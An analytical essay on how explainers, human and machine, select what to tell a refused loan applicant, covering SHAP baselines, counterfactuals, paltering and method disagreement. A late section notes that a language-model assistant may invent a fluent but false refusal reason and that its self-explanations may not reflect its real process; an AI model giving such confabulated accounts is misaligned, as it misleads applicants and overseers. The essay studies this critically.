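Suppose someone asks why Kim didn't vote. "She thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy" gives Kim's *reason*. "She is lazy" gives part of what Malle calls the *causal history* of her reasons, the background that led her to think as she did. To give the reason, you need to know what Kim was thinking, and your answer presents her as someone who considered the matter and decided. Anyone who has met her can call her lazy, which presents her as less in control of what she does. Both answers could be true, but a friend defending Kim will prefer the first if he knows enough to give it.

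### Explaining oneself and explaining others

If access and aims matter, people should explain their own actions differently from other people's, because they know their own reasons and usually want to look good. Malle pooled 173 studies of a different version of this idea, Jones and Nisbett's 1972 proposal that we explain our own actions by the situation and other people's by their character. The average difference was practically zero, between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, although psychology textbooks have long taught the proposal.

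*Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) examines whether the differences predicted by Malle's categories occur. In the first study, 139 students recalled the last time they had tried to explain something about themselves and something about another person, and wrote down both explanations. The table shows the average number of each kind of explanation they gave for intentional actions. The rows on beliefs and desires cover only answers that gave reasons, and the last two rows cover only answers that gave beliefs.

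| Kind of explanation | Own actions | Other people's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1.31 | 0.70 |
| Causal history | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Reasons that were beliefs | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Reasons that were desires | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Beliefs stated as plain fact | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| Beliefs introduced by "thought", "knew" and so on | 0.24 | 0.78 |

The last two rows concern wording. Someone who has turned on a sprinkler will say "The plants were dry", while an onlooker will say "She thought the plants were dry". This comparison is based on only about 34 actions, but the same difference appeared in a later study of 398 students, as did the differences in reasons and beliefs. Overall, people explaining their own actions and onlookers did not reliably differ in whether they cited the person or the situation.

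Two of the later studies help separate access from aims. In one, 50 students described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent, then explained some of what each side had done. Strangers listened to the recordings and explained the same behaviour. When explaining the other party's actions, the students cited more beliefs than the strangers did (0.98 against 0.60), evidently because they knew more about what that person had been thinking. But they gave no more reasons in total (1.45 against 1.47), so knowing somebody well doesn't by itself lead people to explain that person's actions by reasons.

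In the other study, some strangers were asked to manage the impression their explanations gave. They averaged 1.81 reasons, compared with 1.04 for strangers not given this task and 1.79 for the people who had performed the actions. A change of aim was apparently enough to make outsiders explain an action much as the person who did it would, even without inside knowledge. Their wording still marked them as outsiders, because they more often wrote that the person "thought" something than stated it as a fact.

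When the bank writes to the applicant, it is explaining its own action. "Your debt is too high" states the bank's belief as fact. An outsider would more naturally write that the bank considered her debt too high, which gives the same reason but also reminds her that the bank made a judgement she could dispute.

### Teaching a board game

Explainers who only want to help also start from their own idea of what to cover. Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Why to What?*, recorded 20 people as each taught the strategy game Quarto! to someone who had never played it. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 16 squares, and each chooses the piece the other must place. Every piece is tall or short, light or dark, round or square, and solid or hollow. The first player to complete a line of four pieces that share a trait wins. The researchers kept the game out of the room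 and asked the explainers to explain it well enough for the other person to have a chance of winning.

The explanations lasted seven and a half minutes on average. Terfloth and colleagues sorted the content into the game's *architecture* (its pieces, board and rules) and its *relevance* (why these matter to a player). An example of relevance is that you may hand your opponent the piece that beats you. They found 605 passages about architecture and 273 about relevance. Architecture was most dominant in the first third of the conversations, and relevance came up most in the middle.

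Right after each explanation, a researcher replayed the video to the explainer and asked why they had covered what they did. In the ten interviews the team analysed, explainers gave 28 reasons for starting with the architecture, 26 of which concerned their own plans, such as wanting to describe the components before the course of play. They gave 17 reasons for moving on to relevance, nine of which concerned what the explainee needed to know. One explainee, for instance, couldn't see why anyone would choose a piece for an opponent who might win with it, so the explainer had to discuss tactics.

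The figure of 26 out of 28 overstates how self-absorbed the explainers were. It includes a man who wanted to give his future opponent "a picture of the game" so that the opponent would know what kind of game it was, which surely involves thinking about the explainee. The explainers initially lacked information about their particular explainee, and they got it from the conversation. The study is also small, relies on people's accounts of their own motives, and did not measure how well anyone understood the game, so it doesn't show whether starting with the pieces is a good idea. But it does suggest that a written explanation loses what the explainer would have learned from the conversation. The applicant can't interrupt the bank's letter, so she gets only what the bank planned to say without her input.

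### Three heads out of ten tosses

An explainee who suspects the explainer has a stake in the matter still has to decide what to believe. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie, but he doesn't have to tell you everything. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds really are more likely to have one. If you treated each such fact as though you had found it yourself, he could convince you of almost anything if the box had enough features to choose from.

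Yudkowsky's solution is to consider how the speaker chose what to say. You learn that the box has a blue stamp, and also that someone with this job followed some rule in deciding to mention it. He illustrates this with a biased coin, and a slightly different coin shows how much the rule matters.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads two times in three. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If the reporter picked those three tosses at random before looking at them, they are as informative as three tosses you watched. The odds that the coin is biased rise by a factor of

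(2/3)³ ÷ (1/2)³ = 64/27 ≈ 2.37

Now suppose the reporter wants you to think the coin is biased, and names three heads whenever there are at least three to name. You learn only that there were at least three heads. The chance of that is about 0.997 with the biased coin and 0.945 with the fair one, so the odds that the coin is biased rise by a factor of only 0.997 ÷ 0.945 ≈ 1.05.

A third reporter might name every head and nothing else. In that case the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds of bias fall sharply:

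(2/3)³ × (1/3)⁷ ÷ (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

| How the reporter chose | Odds of bias multiplied by | Probability of bias, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| Three tosses at random | 2.37 | 70% |
| Three heads, whenever there are three | 1.05 | 51% |
| Every head | 0.14 | 12% |

The report is word for word the same in every row. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gets an even wider range, from 0.89 to 0.06, for Yudkowsky's original coin, which is biased to land either heads or tails two times in three. Davis stresses that selection can't mislead an ideal reasoner who knows the rule, but can badly mislead someone who is wrong about the rule. With enough tosses, there is almost no limit to how wrong that person can be. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still produce about 100 tails in ten thousand tosses, and a reporter you wrongly believe is impartial can show you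 only those. So people who announce how they select their facts do much less harm than people who select quietly.

Comparing several reporters helps if only one of them is selecting facts, but less if they all have the same reason to leave something out, even if each is fairly honest. If the applicant compares her letter with one from another bank, she won't discover a kind of fact that both banks prefer not to mention.

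A letter listing three weaknesses in her application may resemble the second reporter's three heads. If the bank's staff could find three weaknesses in almost any file, she learns very little from the list about how close she came to getting the loan.

She should still take the letter into account. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument just because someone selected it, since a blue stamp is still evidence. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that it is often hard to argue convincingly for something false, so a convincing case is at least weak evidence for its conclusion. In the discussion below his essay, Yudkowsky also says that your confidence should rise with each point the arguer makes and then drop abruptly when he reaches his "therefore", because you then know that he has no more points to make.

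### When holding back doesn't pay

Economists have shown that in some conditions an interested party gains nothing by withholding facts. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can withhold facts about it but can't falsify them.

The coin example shows how his argument works. Suppose the audience knows that there were ten tosses, and that the reporter can show any of them and wants to be credited with as many heads as possible. A reporter with ten heads will show all ten, so anyone who shows fewer must have at least one tail. A reporter with nine heads will then show all nine, because hiding one would only make people think he had eight or fewer. The same reasoning applies to eight heads, and so on down to one. The audience therefore correctly assumes that every toss it hasn't seen was a tail. Out of self-interest, the reporter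 names every head, like the reporter in the last row of the table.

Milgrom and John Roberts took this further in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), which showed that a sceptical decision-maker can reach the same decision as if she had all the facts, provided she knows what the party informing her wants and which facts it could have disclosed. If she is less sophisticated or less well informed, competition between parties with opposed interests can sometimes lead her to that same decision. This is roughly the theory behind a trial, where each side has a motive to present the facts the other leaves out.

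Most explanations don't meet these conditions. The applicant doesn't know what is in the bank's file, and if it has never occurred to her that years in a job might count, she won't notice when a letter leaves them out. She also can't tell whether a clerk is hiding something or can see only the total on his screen. Nor does she know what the bank would want to hide. A seller always wants its product to seem better, but a bank may want to keep her as a customer, avoid a complaint or stop people from gaming its rule, and each of these aims would lead it to hide different facts. She can't check the facts it does disclose. The argument also assumes that disclosure has no drawbacks, but every extra fact in a letter takes up space and the reader's time, so there is often an innocent reason for leaving one out.

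Scepticism may be the hardest condition to meet. If the letter left out her debt, a sceptical applicant would suspect that the debt mattered, and she would be closer to the truth than a trusting one. But someone this sceptical of every doctor and teacher would learn very little from them.

### True statements that mislead

The bank could also mislead the applicant more actively. Suppose it truthfully writes, "An applicant with your income and debt who had spent five years in her job would have received this loan." If the bank wrote this to make her think she had to wait four years, when paying off 16 thousand of debt would also get her the loan, it was *paltering*, which means misleading someone with a true statement.

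*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as actively using true statements to give a misleading impression. It differs from lying by omission, where someone fails to mention a relevant fact, and from lying by commission, where someone states a falsehood. Rogers gave the example, reported by PsyPost, of President Clinton saying "there is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky. The statement was true because it was in the present tense and the relationship had ended months earlier.

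Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, with more than 1,750 participants in all, and found that paltering is common in negotiations. In one of the studies, according to Time, more than half of a group of executives at Harvard Business School admitted to it. Fradera, who described the work for the British Psychological Society, recounts an experiment in which a buyer concealed commercial plans and a large budget. Paltering worked in the short term. But when participants learned the truth, they judged it as harshly as an outright lie, and were reluctant to do business with either kind of deceiver again. (Other researchers have since challenged the data in other papers by one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, so independent replications of these experiments would be especially welcome.)

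Paltering is a problem for the filter view. A successful palter seems to do well by that view's standards, since every fact in it is true and it serves the explainer's purpose. A defender of the view has to specify whose purpose counts. The natural answer is that the explainer's aims help predict what the explainer will say, while the explainee's aims determine whether the explanation is good for her. By that standard the bank's sentence is a poor explanation, and the participants who felt cheated by the buyer seem to have judged similarly.

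### What the medium leaves out

Honest explainers also have to leave out whatever won't fit the medium. A lecturer has an hour, and her students can't go back over a sentence they missed, as they could with a book. A heatmap can show how much credit each pixel in a photograph gets, which would take many pages to describe in words, but it can't easily express a condition such as "if your debt had been 4 thousand".

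The presence of the object being explained also matters. Terfloth and colleagues kept Quarto! out of the room partly because they expected people to describe the pieces less if they could see them. The game's absence may therefore explain some of the emphasis on architecture in their recordings.

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) measured how much of a program's decision an explainer can convey through a very narrow medium. In their game, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) labels a text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. An explainer then picks a few words from the text and passes them on in no particular order. A "layperson", either a human or a simple program, sees only those words and guesses the label. Communication succeeds if the guess matches the classifier's label, even if that label is wrong.

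A program playing the layperson received ten words from each film review. It matched the classifier 67% of the time when the explainer picked the words at random, and 93% of the time when the explainer picked the words to which the classifier had given the most weight, or *attention*. Longer messages raised the success rate up to a point, then lowered it. Treviso and Martins explain that a layperson learns nothing about the classifier from receiving either no words or the entire review, since someone with the entire review can only form an independent opinion of it. The layperson learns about the classifier from which words the explainer passes on and which it leaves out.

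Treviso and Martins then gave 200 film reviews and 200 pairs of sentences to human laypeople. For each pair, the laypeople judged how the sentences were related, for instance whether the second contradicted the first. They saw all of the second sentence but only selected words from the first. The table gives the percentage of guesses that matched the classifier.

| How the explainer chose words | Reviews, human | Reviews, program | Sentence pairs, human | Sentence pairs, program |
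|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words where a small change would most affect the output | 73.5 | 84.5 | 65.8 | 72.5 |
| Words with the most attention | 89.3 | 93.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| By training together with the program that guesses | 96.8 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 93.5 |

The last row has the best and the worst results for human laypeople. For film reviews, an explainer trained together with its machine partner needed fewer than three words on average, and humans understood them almost perfectly. For sentence pairs, the same kind of training worked well for the program but badly for humans. The joint training had probably produced signals that the two programs could use but that meant little to anyone else, although Treviso and Martins had taken precautions against this, such as banning very common words from the messages. Words that people had highlighted conveyed the right answer to human laypeople 83%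 of the time.

The game measures how well an explainer conveys a verdict, not how well it helps someone assess that verdict. With the jointly trained explainer, humans matched the classifier on 96.75% of film reviews but gave the correct label on only 89.25%, so at least 7.5% of their guesses repeated one of the classifier's mistakes. In those cases, two or three well-chosen words convinced them of the wrong label and gave no hint of the mistake.

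*Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) compared charts and written text as ways of explaining a model's predictions to experts and lay users. Lay users preferred the charts but understood the predictions significantly less well with them. A bank that asked its customers to choose between a chart and a letter could therefore easily send them the one they understood less. In a second round, combining charts and text improved understanding over charts alone, particularly for lay users, and the combined explanations were no harder to use.

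## Who sets the context when a machine gives the explanation?

A clerk who writes to the refused applicant can look at her file, guess what she wants to know and change his mind halfway down the page. The designer of a program that writes such letters has to decide in advance, probably without any particular applicant in mind,

- which facts the program can draw on (perhaps only the score and the verdict, or perhaps also the inputs, the weights and other people's records);
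- what the program compares the applicant with;
- how many reasons it gives;
- what vocabulary it uses, such as "years in the job", "employment stability" or "under two years";
- how it displays the result, for instance as a sentence, a ranked list or a bar chart.

Some of these decisions were made before anyone thought about explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, imagine a model that diagnoses a disease from data such as age and blood pressure. The real cause is smoking, but nobody recorded who smokes. An explanation program could name age as the cause, because its pool of facts includes age but not smoking. At the bank, whoever chose the model's three inputs left out savings, so no accurate letter could cite an applicant's savings as a reason.

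### Where a number gets its meaning

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) separates two steps that people often confuse, explanation and interpretation. It defines explanation as "the process of describing one or more facts" in a way that helps a person understand something related to them, and interpretation as assigning meaning to that description. The facts here are mathematical, such as the parameters of a neural network, and they hold however anyone interprets them. The meaning comes from what the paper calls a contract, an agreement on how to read the description. A heatmap, for example, needs an agreement about which colours stand for high values.

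Suppose the bank's program calculates "−12" for the applicant's years in her job. The designer decides that the letter will present this number as "the main reason for our decision". From the same calculation, the letter could equally have called it "the thing to work on first", which would be bad advice, since the applicant can't gain years in her job any faster.

Palacio and colleagues apply their definitions to LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used programs for feature attribution. Both repeatedly alter the inputs, record how the output changes and fit a simple linear model to the results, which gives one number per input. LIME's number represents the input's influence close to this particular case, while SHAP's represents a share of a payout, under a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing winnings among cooperating players. Someone looking at similar bar charts from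 the two programs couldn't tell that the numbers mean different things. Palacio and colleagues hold the people who propose a method responsible for stating how to interpret its results. That seems right, but the applicant never agreed to that interpretation, as a party to a contract normally would.

Often another person interprets the numbers before they reach the explainee. *GFGE* describes an analyst who interprets the evidence using one set of assumptions and selects an account of it. The explainee then interprets that account using a different set of assumptions.

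The choice of vocabulary also affects the numbers in an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines what happens when a designer replaces a feature's exact values with a few bands, such as "under two years", without changing the prediction model. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% of cases the SHAP values changed a lot while the prediction stayed the same. Mostly the sizes of the features' shares changed and the top feature stayed the same, so a ranked list would miss much of the change visible in a bar chart.

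### Compared with whom?

For a rule as simple as the bank's, each input's share of the score is

share = weight × (actual value − baseline value)

SHAP gives the same answer here. It switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values in every possible order and averages each input's effect, but with this rule the order makes no difference.

Suppose the average applicant earns 45 thousand, owes 15 thousand and has been in the same job for 4 years. Then the shares are 1 × (40 − 45) = −5 for the refused applicant's income, −1 × (20 − 15) = −5 for her debt, and 4 × (1 − 4) = −12 for her time in the job. The table shows the same calculation with three other baselines.

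| Baseline | Its income, debt and years | Its score | Share of income | Share of debt | Share of years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 45, 15, 4 | 46 | −5 | −5 | −12 |
| Average approved applicant | 60, 10, 4 | 66 | −20 | −10 | −12 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 42, 10, 2 | 40 | −2 | −10 | −4 |
| Zero for everything | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +40 | −20 | +4 |

In every row, the shares add up to the difference between her score of 24 and the baseline's score, so all four attributions are faithful. But the main reason for the refusal is her short time in the job in the first row, her income in the second, and her debt in the last two.

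American lenders have official permission to choose between two of these rows. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quote guidance from 1985 on the reasons that lenders must give for refusing credit. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those at or slightly above the pass mark. This bank could therefore blame either her job or her debt and follow the guidance both times. (Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders actually use either method.)

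Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the assumptions behind such methods and conclude that every method makes some. They describe a baseline as the answer to the question "Compared to what?", which makes it a contrast class in numerical form. A black image at least looks like a missing photograph, but no salary figure resembles a missing salary. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result.

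The people who barely passed seem the best comparison for this applicant, because the shares then add up to exactly the 16 points she lacked. A regulator who wants to know how the bank treats her compared with its customers in general would have good reason to prefer another row.

*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data hardly matters as long as the data resemble the model's training data. That is fair for two large samples of the same population, but going from all applicants to approved applicants changes the population. Small samples can also differ enough to matter. SHAP programs often fill in missing inputs from about 100 background cases. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran them with different random samples for the same model and applicant. In one example, where a model refuses Alice a loan, one run highlights the loan's size,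 its duration and her existing credit lines, while another highlights her savings, checking account and credit history.

How often this happens varies greatly. With one type of neural network on a large credit dataset, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. With the same type of network on two smaller datasets, one also about credit, the usual leading feature came first in about 96–97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues also tried condensing the background cases into clusters. This made the results much more repeatable, but the top features often differed from those calculated with the full data. A designer could use this method to make letters consistent, and no applicant would notice that the comparison had changed.

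### When the methods disagree

Some methods use no baseline and report how much the output changes per unit of each input. At the bank, such a method would return 1 for income, −1 for debt and 4 for years in the job, so time in the job would rank first for every applicant. If the designer recorded it in months, its value would be one third, and it would rank last.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often such differences arise. They applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets, covering criminal records, loans, news articles and photographs. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top words in the same position. The strongest and weakest agreement both occurred with photographs. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large patches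 of an image in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be identical), while two other methods ranked individual pixels in almost unrelated orders (0.001).

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In a separate study, people who worked with these methods had to say which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

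Much of this disagreement, like the one at the bank, is between correct answers to different questions. That is still a problem, because applicants aren't told which question their explanation answers, and the person who chose the method may not have known that they were also choosing the question.

A designer can also remove the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give similar explanations of it, with an adjustable setting for how much they disagree. A bank may then have fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but agreement produced by training is not independent evidence that any of the methods is right.

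The choice of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed on at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they shared none. Sometimes only one model had a person's sex in its top three, so an auditor would have flagged that model and not the other. Both explanations may be faithful in such cases, because the models reach the same prediction in different ways.

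Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, presents a simpler test as further evidence of the problem, though the results are rather encouraging. Li adapted an example from earlier research, in which a formula turns four inputs into a credit score, then trained five kinds of model on data simulated from it and calculated SHAP values for each. The values differed, but the same two inputs came first and second in all five models, as they do in the formula. Two models swapped the other two inputs, which were almost tied in the formula (25 against 24). When the true pattern is simple and the inputs are unrelated, choosing a different model may change little that an applicant would care about.

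### Which route to approval?

A counterfactual explanation compares the applicant with the nearest version of herself who would have got the loan, rather than with an average applicant, so the designer has to define "nearest". With nothing else changed, she would have got the loan with an income of 56 thousand, a debt of 4 thousand or five years in the job. A program that looked for the smallest change in the raw numbers would choose years in the job, because that number would change by 4 rather than 16.

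Designers usually put the features on a common scale first, based on how much each one varies in the training data. Barocas and colleagues call this somewhat arbitrary. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might make it $10,000. For this applicant the tipping point is $4,000. If a year is worth more than that, the program will recommend that she earn more, and if it is worth less, that she wait. Neither scale reflects how hard the changes would be for her. Someone about to inherit money, for example, could pay off the debt in a week.

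The program also assumes that everything else stays the same. Barocas and colleagues point out that people often raise their income by changing jobs, which resets their time in employment. If the applicant takes a new job that pays 56 thousand, her score on her first day will be 56 − 20 + 0 = 36, and the bank will refuse her again. If she waits two years for a raise instead, 48 thousand will be enough.

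The obvious remedy is to give her all three changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early proposal for this kind of explanation, notes that a varied set will often be more informative than the single closest change. But many lenders want to keep their models secret, and Barocas and colleagues warn that enough explanations would reveal the model. At this bank, three would be enough for anyone who knew that the rule was a weighted sum to work out that a year in the job counts as much as 4 thousand of income, that each thousand of debt cancels a thousand of income, and where the pass mark lies. The applicant would benefit from knowing this, but a bank worried about people gaming its rule would have a reason to send only one explanation.

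So the bank, or the designer on its behalf, decides which change she hears about. Barocas and colleagues think this gives lenders a power that few people anticipated. For example, a lender could describe the change that would get her a high-interest loan without mentioning the one that would get her a cheaper loan. Even a lender that wanted to help would have trouble choosing well, because it would need to know about her health, family and plans. Collecting that information would intrude on the autonomy that the explanation is supposed to protect.

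A different purpose would call for a different choice. A letter meant to justify the refusal should name whatever counted most heavily against her, even if she can do nothing about it, while one meant to guide her should name what she can most easily change. Barocas and colleagues observe that people rarely discuss this choice, or even recognise that they are making one.

### Explanations that suit their builders

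Designers may make such oversights because they picture a user like themselves. In *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued that most AI researchers were building explanatory systems for themselves rather than for the intended users. They looked at 17 papers on explainable AI from a workshop's reading list. One based its method on research into how people explain things, and four used data from human behaviour to evaluate their results. They offered this small survey only as an illustration.

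In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger search. They found 18,254 papers that used terms related to explainability, of which 128 (0.7%) reported some form of human study. This percentage probably exaggerates the problem, because researchers can mention explainability without promising to explain anything to the public, and a keyword search can miss studies. Even if the search missed nine out of ten studies, the true share would be only about 7%.

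In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) observed designers at work by asking 194 participants on a graduate course to write explanations for an imaginary device that photographs people's eyes and checks for damage from diabetes. Each participant had about eight hours of work. In one of the two experiments, the instructions specified a handbook for nurses and volunteers and a handout for patients. Most participants still wrote explanations that suited developers and would have baffled nurses and patients.

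Evidently, it was not enough to tell designers who the explainee is. The participants' course may be partly to blame, since it had concentrated on technical methods such as LIME. Nahar and colleagues also report that users generally don't ask for technical detail. They would rather know that a model is involved, what data it uses and whether outsiders have audited it. A feature attribution contains none of this, however well the designer presents it.

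Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, suggest why engineers find AI explanation methods more helpful than other people do. Most of these methods replace a complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly near a particular case. Scientists use simple models similarly. Newtonian physics, for example, is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows these limits can use it safely, but someone who doesn't may be misled.

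An example of Miller's illustrates the limits of using a single number for a feature's importance. You think a creature is a bee because you have heard that it has six legs and four wings. If you hear that it has three wings, you will probably assume that it lost one. If you hear that it has two, you may decide it is a fly. You will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings.

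Mittelstadt and colleagues compare the simple models to a do-it-yourself kit that a trained person can use to answer "what if" questions. The engineer investigating complaints at the bank could use such a kit, but the applicant needs somebody to have done the work already.

### When the explainer doesn't want a challenge

The designers discussed so far were at worst inattentive, but Bordt and colleagues also consider designers with something to gain. In what they call a cooperative context, such as a team fixing its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial context, the two sides have opposed interests. Their standard example is a refused loan. If the bank expects the applicant to use its explanation against it, it would prefer to give one she can't contest.

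The bank could influence the explanation without lying. Bordt and colleagues list four things it could adjust: the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the boundary between approval and refusal, and the reference data. On a public dataset of German loans, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. When they replaced the model with another type, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a typical person still worked.

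The reference data may be the easiest to abuse. Suppose a bank's model took points away from women. If the bank compared each woman only with other women, the share for her sex would be zero, however large its weight, because she and the reference group don't differ in sex. Bordt and colleagues construct a similar example with two groups, in which changing the reference data moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

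They conclude that an examiner with enough access to check the explanations would do better to ignore them and test the model directly. At this bank, the examiner could enter the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex.

Hwang and colleagues' results suggest an even easier trick, which is to rerun SHAP until it produces a convenient list. However, all of this shows only that lenders have the opportunity to manipulate explanations. The demonstrations used the researchers' own models and public data, and do not show how often real lenders do it. Counterfactual explanations also leave less room for abuse than attributions do. If an applicant meets the stated terms and the bank still refuses her, she knows the explanation was false, unless the bank has changed the model in the meantime. The bank is therefore mostly limited to choosing which true statement to send.

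### Who sets the context for a language model?

If the bank replaced its letters with an assistant that runs on a large language model, it would no longer be clear who the designer was, because at least three parties would each have set part of the context.

The company that developed the model influenced it through training. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes how such models learn to predict words from huge amounts of text before developers refine them with human feedback and hand-picked examples. This gives a model general habits, such as how long its answers are and which reasons it tends to mention first. The people who provided the feedback were probably not thinking about this bank's applicants.

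In developers' terms, the bank is the operator. It writes standing instructions, which customers usually can't see, and decides which records the model can read. It might tell the model to keep answers under a hundred words, never discuss the weights, and recommend the bank's own debt adviser.

The applicant supplies the rest of the context in her prompt. She states a purpose if she writes that she wants to reapply by spring, and she sets the contrast class if she asks why the bank refused her but not her neighbour. She could not have set the contrast class if the explanation had come in a letter.

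She may also set some of the context without meaning to. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that a model's output can shift with the age, cultural background or emotional state it attributes to the user. They regard this as a risk because it makes targeted manipulation possible. But good teachers also adapt to the explainee, and a model that gave everyone the same answer would be as impersonal as a form letter. The important question is whether an angry customer gets different facts or only different wording. Li adds that different prompts can lead to dramatically different outputs, so two applicants with identical files may receive different reasons.

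The pool of facts is harder to control as well. A clerk who can see only the total and the verdict has to admit that he doesn't know why the applicant failed, but a language model with the same two facts can still produce a fluent reason. It might mention her short credit history, a common reason for refusing loans, even though this bank's rule doesn't use it. Nobody at the bank put that statement in the pool or chose to send it.

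Suppose the assistant's answer leaves out her debt. The training may have favoured short answers, the bank may have told the model to avoid the subject, or she may have asked only about her job. She can see her own prompt but not the bank's instructions. The bank can see both but probably knows little about the training. The developer knows most about the training but may never see the conversation. She could ask the model why it left out the debt, but the reply would be another generated answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues say it is unclear whether the reasoning models give reflects how they reached their output.

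### Clerks have scripts too

One could object that none of this is unique to machines. Barocas and colleagues describe the sample form that accompanies the American credit rules, which lists acceptable reasons such as "length of employment" and "unable to verify income". In practice, lenders give no more than four reasons. They don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. A human clerk who followed the form could have written the vague letter about "time in employment".

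The objection is right that much of the context comes from institutions. They decided what to tell refused applicants long before programs wrote the letters, and they sometimes had good reasons for using a script. Palacio and colleagues mention that giving different explanations for two identical cases may be unfair, and this can happen whenever clerks improvise.

But a clerk can usually tell when the script doesn't fit. If the applicant says she needs the loan by spring, he can put the form down and talk about her debt, or at least find a colleague who is allowed to. A program that prints letters doesn't receive that information. Bordt and colleagues add that people trust human explainers partly because they deal with them repeatedly, and an explainer who gave a false explanation would lose their trust. This argument is weaker for a call centre, where the applicant will probably never speak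 to the same person again.

Automation also makes a poor choice of baseline easier to correct, a point missing from the objection. The choice misinforms every applicant in the same way, so an engineer can find it, change it and reprint last year's letters to see which main reasons would have been different, which nobody can do with a clerk's conversations. A language model is in some ways closer to the clerk, since it can respond when the applicant mentions the spring, but whether it then brings up her debt may depend on an instruction she can't read.

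## How can a machine's explanation be judged when its designer chose the context?

Suppose the bank asks somebody to check whether its program writes good refusal letters. The checker asks the designer what the letters are for, and the designer answers that each should give a true reason for the refusal in under twenty words. "The main reason was your time in employment" is a good letter by that standard, but a bad one if the letters are supposed to help people get a loan later.

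The designer's choice of context is a serious difficulty for the filter view. If an explanation is good only relative to a context, a designer can pass any inspection, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing a context in which the explanation succeeds. The facts alone don't identify the letter the applicant needs, though a defender of the ontic view might say we should judge explanations only by the facts. The bank could compare her with four baselines and get three different main reasons for the refusal, all faithful to the model.

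### Four tests of a letter

The checker can ask whether a letter is faithful to the model, whether the applicant finds it plausible, whether the facts it omits would have changed her conclusion, and whether it helps her do what she wants. Here is how four possible letters do on these tests, assuming she could find 16 thousand to pay off her debt.

| Letter | Faithful? | Plausible? | Would the omitted facts change her conclusion? | Could it get her a loan by the spring? |
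|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The main reason was your time in employment." | Yes, compared with the average applicant | Probably | Yes, because she would learn that her debt matters | No |
| "We require an income of at least 50 thousand." | No | Probably | Yes, because with that income she would score only 34 | No |
| "We refuse anyone who owes more than 4 thousand." | No, because her neighbour owes 20 thousand | Probably | Yes, because a higher income would also do | Yes |
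| "With a debt of 4 thousand and no other change, you would have got the loan." | Yes | Probably | Only if she thinks there is no other way | Yes |

All four letters would probably convince someone who doesn't know the bank's rule, so plausibility doesn't help the checker choose between them. Whether a letter is faithful also doesn't determine whether it is useful. The letter about her time in employment is true but doesn't help her. The letter about owing more than 4 thousand is false, but acting on it would get her the loan.

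Researchers measure an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with what the model does. For a counterfactual explanation, they can enter the changes it describes and see whether the output changes. For a feature attribution, they can alter the highly ranked inputs and see whether these affect the output more than the others do. These tests are fairly cheap because they require access to the model but no applicants. Without applicants, however, they can't reveal when a letter is true but doesn't answer the applicant's question.

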